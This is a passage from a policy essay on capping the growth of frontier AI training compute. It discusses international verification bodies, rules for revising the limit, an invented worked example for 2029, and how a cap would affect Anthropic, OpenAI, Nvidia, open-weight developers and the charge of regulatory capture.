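An agency with many members could cover countries that a bilateral deal leaves out, including any that might host data centers for developers trying to avoid the limit. In May 2023, OpenAI modeled its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that comparison suggests the agency would have a smaller role in setting a cap than OpenAI's text implies. The IAEA mostly verifies limits that governments have negotiated. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, governments decided how far Iran could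 enrich uranium, and IAEA inspectors checked that it complied. Under a similar arrangement for AI, countries would negotiate the growth factor and the agency would measure the FLOP used in training.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would prohibit everyone else from training above a compute threshold, for which the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. Training above a lower threshold could trigger audits and closer monitoring by national governments. MAGIC would reduce the prohibition threshold as algorithms improved.

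Everyone outside MAGIC would face a falling cap. MAGIC itself would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and expand only if it succeeded. Nobody would have to divide an allowance among competing companies. However, MAGIC would both want to scale up and judge whether doing so was safe, and no rival could show that it had judged wrongly. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralizing research might make it slower and less varied. They don't address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible.

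The paper proposes relying on cloud companies to enforce the threshold, since they already track how much computing their customers use. That would miss much of today's frontier training, because developers such as Google and xAI train on their own chips. Governments would have to inspect those developers' sites or control the supply of chips, which the paper also suggests.

China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman said after the September summit (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without American support, an agency could not inspect most of the companies it was meant to limit.

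### Rules for changing the limit

The founders of whichever body is in charge have to decide how much discretion to give it. A formula still sets the allowance when members disagree, and it gives lobbyists less to argue about. Discretion lets regulators respond when an algorithm suddenly makes each FLOP much more productive, but it also lets them loosen the limit, as officials did with American chip controls. After months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the company's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report, although none had shipped.

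As a compromise, regulators could choose the allowed growth rate, g, each year within a range set by law. The law would also have to set a default in case they can't agree. If the limit rose on schedule by default, regulators who wanted faster growth could get it by refusing to vote for anything else, and those who wanted a halt could do the same if the default were to leave the limit unchanged.

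Annual revision matches how often most of the relevant data arrives, and both SB 53 and H.R. 10538 use it. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit set in January will, by the following January, allow a model that would have needed three times as much compute when the limit was set. Revising the limit every three months would reduce this effect, but it would also lead to more frequent lobbying and give developers less time to plan. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that frontier runs may soon last about nine months, so the limit could change three times during a single run.

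Emergencies need a faster procedure, and the power to lower a limit quickly is easier to justify than the power to raise it. A national law could let the head of the regulator lower the limit for 30 days, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, perhaps on the advice of evaluators working inside the companies. The law would have to state whether runs already under way must stop. An emergency cut will have little effect for months if those runs may continue, but if they must stop, a false alarm could cost developers hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of work.

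A cap on total compute or the number of large runs would have to be divided, but a cap on the size of any single training run would not, since every developer could train up to it. Dividing the allowance among countries based on their existing compute would preserve the American lead, while equal shares would end it. Each government could then give companies shares based on past use, auction the shares or let companies trade them, with some set aside for newcomers.

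The regulator would need each run's dates, chip records, training stages and teacher models. Much of that is commercially sensitive, but outsiders could judge the regulator's work from the permitted limit, the counting method and each company's total. Company agreements under the Schiff–Banks bill would be much less open. The bill withholds the companies' notices from the public, so outsiders might never learn what growth factor the developers chose.

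### An invented example: the limit for 2029

Suppose a national law sets a baseline of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2027 and a normal growth factor of 1.58. The limit is then 7.9 × 10^26 in 2028 and, if the factor stays the same, 1.25 × 10^27 in 2029. Lawmakers chose the factor so that effective compute would grow about 4.7 times a year (1.58 × 3), assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. Each autumn, a board may change the factor to stay near that target, but only to a value between 1.3 and 1.8.

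By 1 September 2028, developers have submitted the records of their largest training runs. One developer reports 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors find that it left out the compute used to generate private training text with another model. The corrected total is 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 5% over the limit. Under the law, the excess comes off the company's allowance for the next year.

The board's staff then estimate how fast algorithms have improved. Three reasonable methods give three answers:

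| Estimated yearly gain | Factor g that meets the target | Limit for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.37 | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 4 | 1.19 | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest limit is five times the lowest, and all three factors fall outside the range that the law allows. The board publishes the estimates on 1 October, takes comments for a month and settles on a gain of 4. This gives a growth factor of 1.19, which is below the legal minimum, so g is set to the minimum of 1.3. The limit for 2029 is then 1.03 × 10^27 FLOP, 18% less than scheduled. If g later returned to 1.58, the limit would stay about five months behind the original schedule.

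The board announces its decision on 1 December. Under this law, a run must comply with the limit in force when it ends. A company that began a nine-month run in October, expecting to be allowed 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, now has to stop at 82% of the planned compute. The board could prevent this by announcing limits two years in advance, but its estimates of algorithmic progress would then be two years old when each limit took effect.

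## Which companies would gain or lose

A company that has to stop a training run early loses part of its investment, but it may still gain overall if the same rule holds its rivals back more. Whether a growth cap would favor the leading developers depends largely on whether regulators set one limit for everyone or set each company's limit as a multiple of the compute it used in past runs.

### One limit or many

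Suppose a leader's largest training run uses 10 units of compute and a follower's uses 1. Without a cap, both would grow their runs fivefold a year. Where a cap applies, runs grow by a factor of 1.58 a year. The table shows each company's largest run after three years.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,250 | 125 | 10 times |
| One limit for all, starting at the leader's run | 39 | 39 | None |
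| Each company's own past run, multiplied by 1.58 a year | 39 | 3.9 | 10 times |

Suppose a leading company starts with ten times as much training compute as a follower. If one limit applies to all companies, the follower catches up after two years because it can keep growing fivefold a year while the leader can't. If each company's growth is capped separately, the follower needs five years just to reach the leader's starting point, however much money it raises. Without a cap, the follower starts equally far behind but can try to close the gap by spending more.

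Under a shared limit on the largest training run, the leader would still have more compute for the rest of its R&D. Suppose the leader has 100 units of R&D compute, the follower has 20, and each uses a tenth of it for its largest run. The leader then has 90 units left for other work, five times the follower's 18. If the follower raises its largest run from 2 units to a shared limit of 10, it has only 10 units left, a ninth of what the leader has. A shared limit on all R&D compute would help the follower more.

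Separate limits could also favor unexpected companies. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, so limits based on published figures would give xAI the largest allowance, even though people usually consider xAI a follower. Meta's allowance would be ten times larger if the baseline were set after its tenfold scale-up in 2026 instead of just before it.

### What the leaders have at stake

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the end of the first day of trading, investors valued it at about $1.8 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue to employees and others (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

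A cap could save Anthropic money. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). But a cap on single runs would cut only a small part of this spending. At OpenAI, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of R&D compute spending in 2024.

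Freeing chips to serve customers is probably worth more. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus (its disclosure document for investors), a shortage of compute rather than demand limits the company's growth. Chips that a cap kept out of a larger training run could therefore start earning money almost immediately.

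Under a cap, each model might also earn money for longer. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and that neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has led the market for long. If rivals improved more slowly, Anthropic would not have to replace its models so often. But the revenue figure is also a reason for Anthropic to oppose a cap, since customers evidently pay for improvement and might spend less if the next model were only slightly better.

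Anthropic has a stronger reason to oppose some kinds of cap because of its compute contracts. Reuters reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, with about 80% of it due whether or not Anthropic used the chips. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion includes spending that isn't firmly committed, and the public filing redacts the total. The lower figure averages about $52 billion a year, compared with roughly $14 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze profit margins if demand slows.

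A cap on single training runs would still let Anthropic use all its chips for customers and experiments, whereas a limit on total compute might force it to pay for chips it was not allowed to run. A leading company acting purely on commercial grounds might therefore accept the first rule and oppose the second.

Investors also expect a lot of growth. Observer reports that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. That is almost three times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in about $17 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). OpenAI is in a similar position. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly equal to the annualized revenue the company reported to investors in October, according to a Reuters source. OpenAI may list its own shares as early as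 2027.

Shareholders could not easily overrule Anthropic's management if it chose to slow down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake that elects a majority of the board. But the founders would still care about the share price if they needed to raise more money or pay employees in stock.

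### Followers and open-weight developers

A company's competitive position is a poor guide to its stated view of a shared limit. Meta and xAI would both become more competitive under one, but their chief executives have taken different positions. Mark Zuckerberg wants each company to decide for itself, while Elon Musk supported the direction of Amodei's September essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

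SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, also sells compute to other AI companies. Anthropic has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for compute over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). Slower progress at Anthropic would help SpaceXAI sell its own models, but SpaceXAI could lose one of its largest customers if total compute were limited.

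Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models processed more than half of all text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still captured nearly two-thirds of the spending. Under a shared limit, open-weight developers could keep growing until they reached it, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for a closed model.

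Open-weight developers would also lose, because some train on the leaders' outputs, as MiniMax did with Claude's, and would have less to learn if the leaders' models stopped improving. A rule like Aguirre's, which counts the teacher model's compute toward the student's total, would also push some of their models over the limit.

### Chip makers, cloud providers and customers

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. A cap on single training runs would have little direct effect on those sales as long as customers wanted more chips for inference and experiments. A limit on the world's chip capacity would hurt Nvidia far more. If the company could increase the computing power it sold by only 58% a year while performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, its revenue would grow by about 6% a year.

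A strict limit on chips could leave Nvidia with supplies it can't sell, because it has already made commitments that assume much higher sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. About $203 billion of that falls in the financial year that starts in early 2027. If those supplies went into products sold at Nvidia's current gross margin of about 75%, they would support roughly $810 billion of sales, compared with $463 billion a year at the latest quarter's pace.

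Google, Amazon and Microsoft would feel the effects of a cap more slowly, because Anthropic has promised them about $250 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. All three also joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares, along with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. But major cloud providers sell competing models too, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a cap slowed Anthropic down, Google might lose as a shareholder and supplier but gain as a rival.

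Companies that only use AI would probably lose the least at first. An Observer columnist who works with such businesses writes that many still use AI for basic tasks that older models can already do. Several models handle most office work equally well, so buyers choose the cheapest. These companies might benefit if developers moved chips from training to running models for customers and lowered their prices. A drug company waiting for a much better research model would have more to lose.

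### Words and conduct

Supporting pacing has set the leading companies back only a little so far. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

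In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe, but it removed the promise in February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus on 1 June and argued three days later that the world should keep the option of a pause. The timing looks awkward but is weak evidence of motive, because a company can want both to raise money and to have a rule that restrains its whole industry.

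The final prospectus was more commercial in tone. Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but would otherwise pace development only if the whole industry did. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI systems build their successors, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A growth cap would leave much of that plan intact. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict the plan directly and affect developers with the newest models most, so it would be an odd proposal if he only wanted to protect a lead.

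On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to spend as long on training and deployment as it took to be confident that AI systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The six-week delay, announced eleven days later, is consistent with that promise, but Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October filing.

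OpenAI's record on legislation is harder to reconcile with its statements. In September it called for mandatory national regulation. That same week, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that he wanted the company to have a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, but that doesn't address the complaint about audits. OpenAI may prefer federal rules to differing state laws. If so, its position on audits in a federal bill would be better evidence of whether it supports them.

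In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to a Semafor report cited by UA.News, one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to set stricter standards and that following federal rules should not protect companies from liability. His position would increase Anthropic's own legal exposure, although he stated it only after the leak.

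*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) gives an estimate of $1.2 billion for AI lobbying in 2026 but cites no source. Even an accurate total would not show how much companies spent for or against limits on the pace of AI development. No company is known to have lobbied for a growth cap.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and he repeated the charge of capture after Amodei's November essay. He argued that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Chen makes the same argument about a laboratory with 40 employees. In September, NPR reported a related criticism that a slowdown could strengthen the frontier labs just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI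 freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

Sacks's argument applies better to audits than to a growth cap, because a small company far below the limit might only have to report its training compute. The FRONTIER Act exempts almost every small company by covering only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, although Chen writes that current legislative drafts don't appear to adjust their requirements for company size. The danger for small companies would be the counting rules. Under Nardo's effective training footprint, a company that customized a large open-weight model would have to count all of that model's compute as its own and might have no allowance left for its changes.

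The criticism that NPR reported applies to separate limits but not to a shared one.

Defenders of the companies reply that a developer in a race can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone. Nolan reports that, according to experts, no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want a neutral body to verify that they are all slowing down together. Economist Alex Tabarrok, according to UA.News, argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. But officials could still settle the baseline and counting rules quietly later, and those rules would determine which companies benefit.

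Wanting a rule for everyone doesn't prove sincerity either. Suppose bigger training runs mostly win customers from rivals. The companies could then all make more money by agreeing to spend less, and each would still insist that the others join. A cartel and a group of worried developers would thus make the same request. What they do when a rule is costly to them is more informative:

| Observation | Would suggest they want protection | Would suggest they want to slow down | Record so far |
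|---|---|---|---|
| Type of limit they support | Separate limits based on past runs | One limit that lets followers catch up | No leader is known to have backed either |
| Use of freed compute | Almost all goes to paying customers | Much of it goes to published safety research | Companies don't publish enough data |
| Position on rules that cost them money | They oppose audits and liability | They support both, including in the states | Mixed |
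| Response when a rival pulls ahead | They end their own delay | They keep to it | Not yet tested for long |

None of these tests would be conclusive by itself. A company with large bills to pay might sell its spare compute even if it sincerely wanted to slow down, and executives in the same company may have different motives. The last test may come soon, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. If Anthropic did so after a rival released a stronger model, it would give up sales without holding anyone else back, and regulatory capture could hardly explain that.
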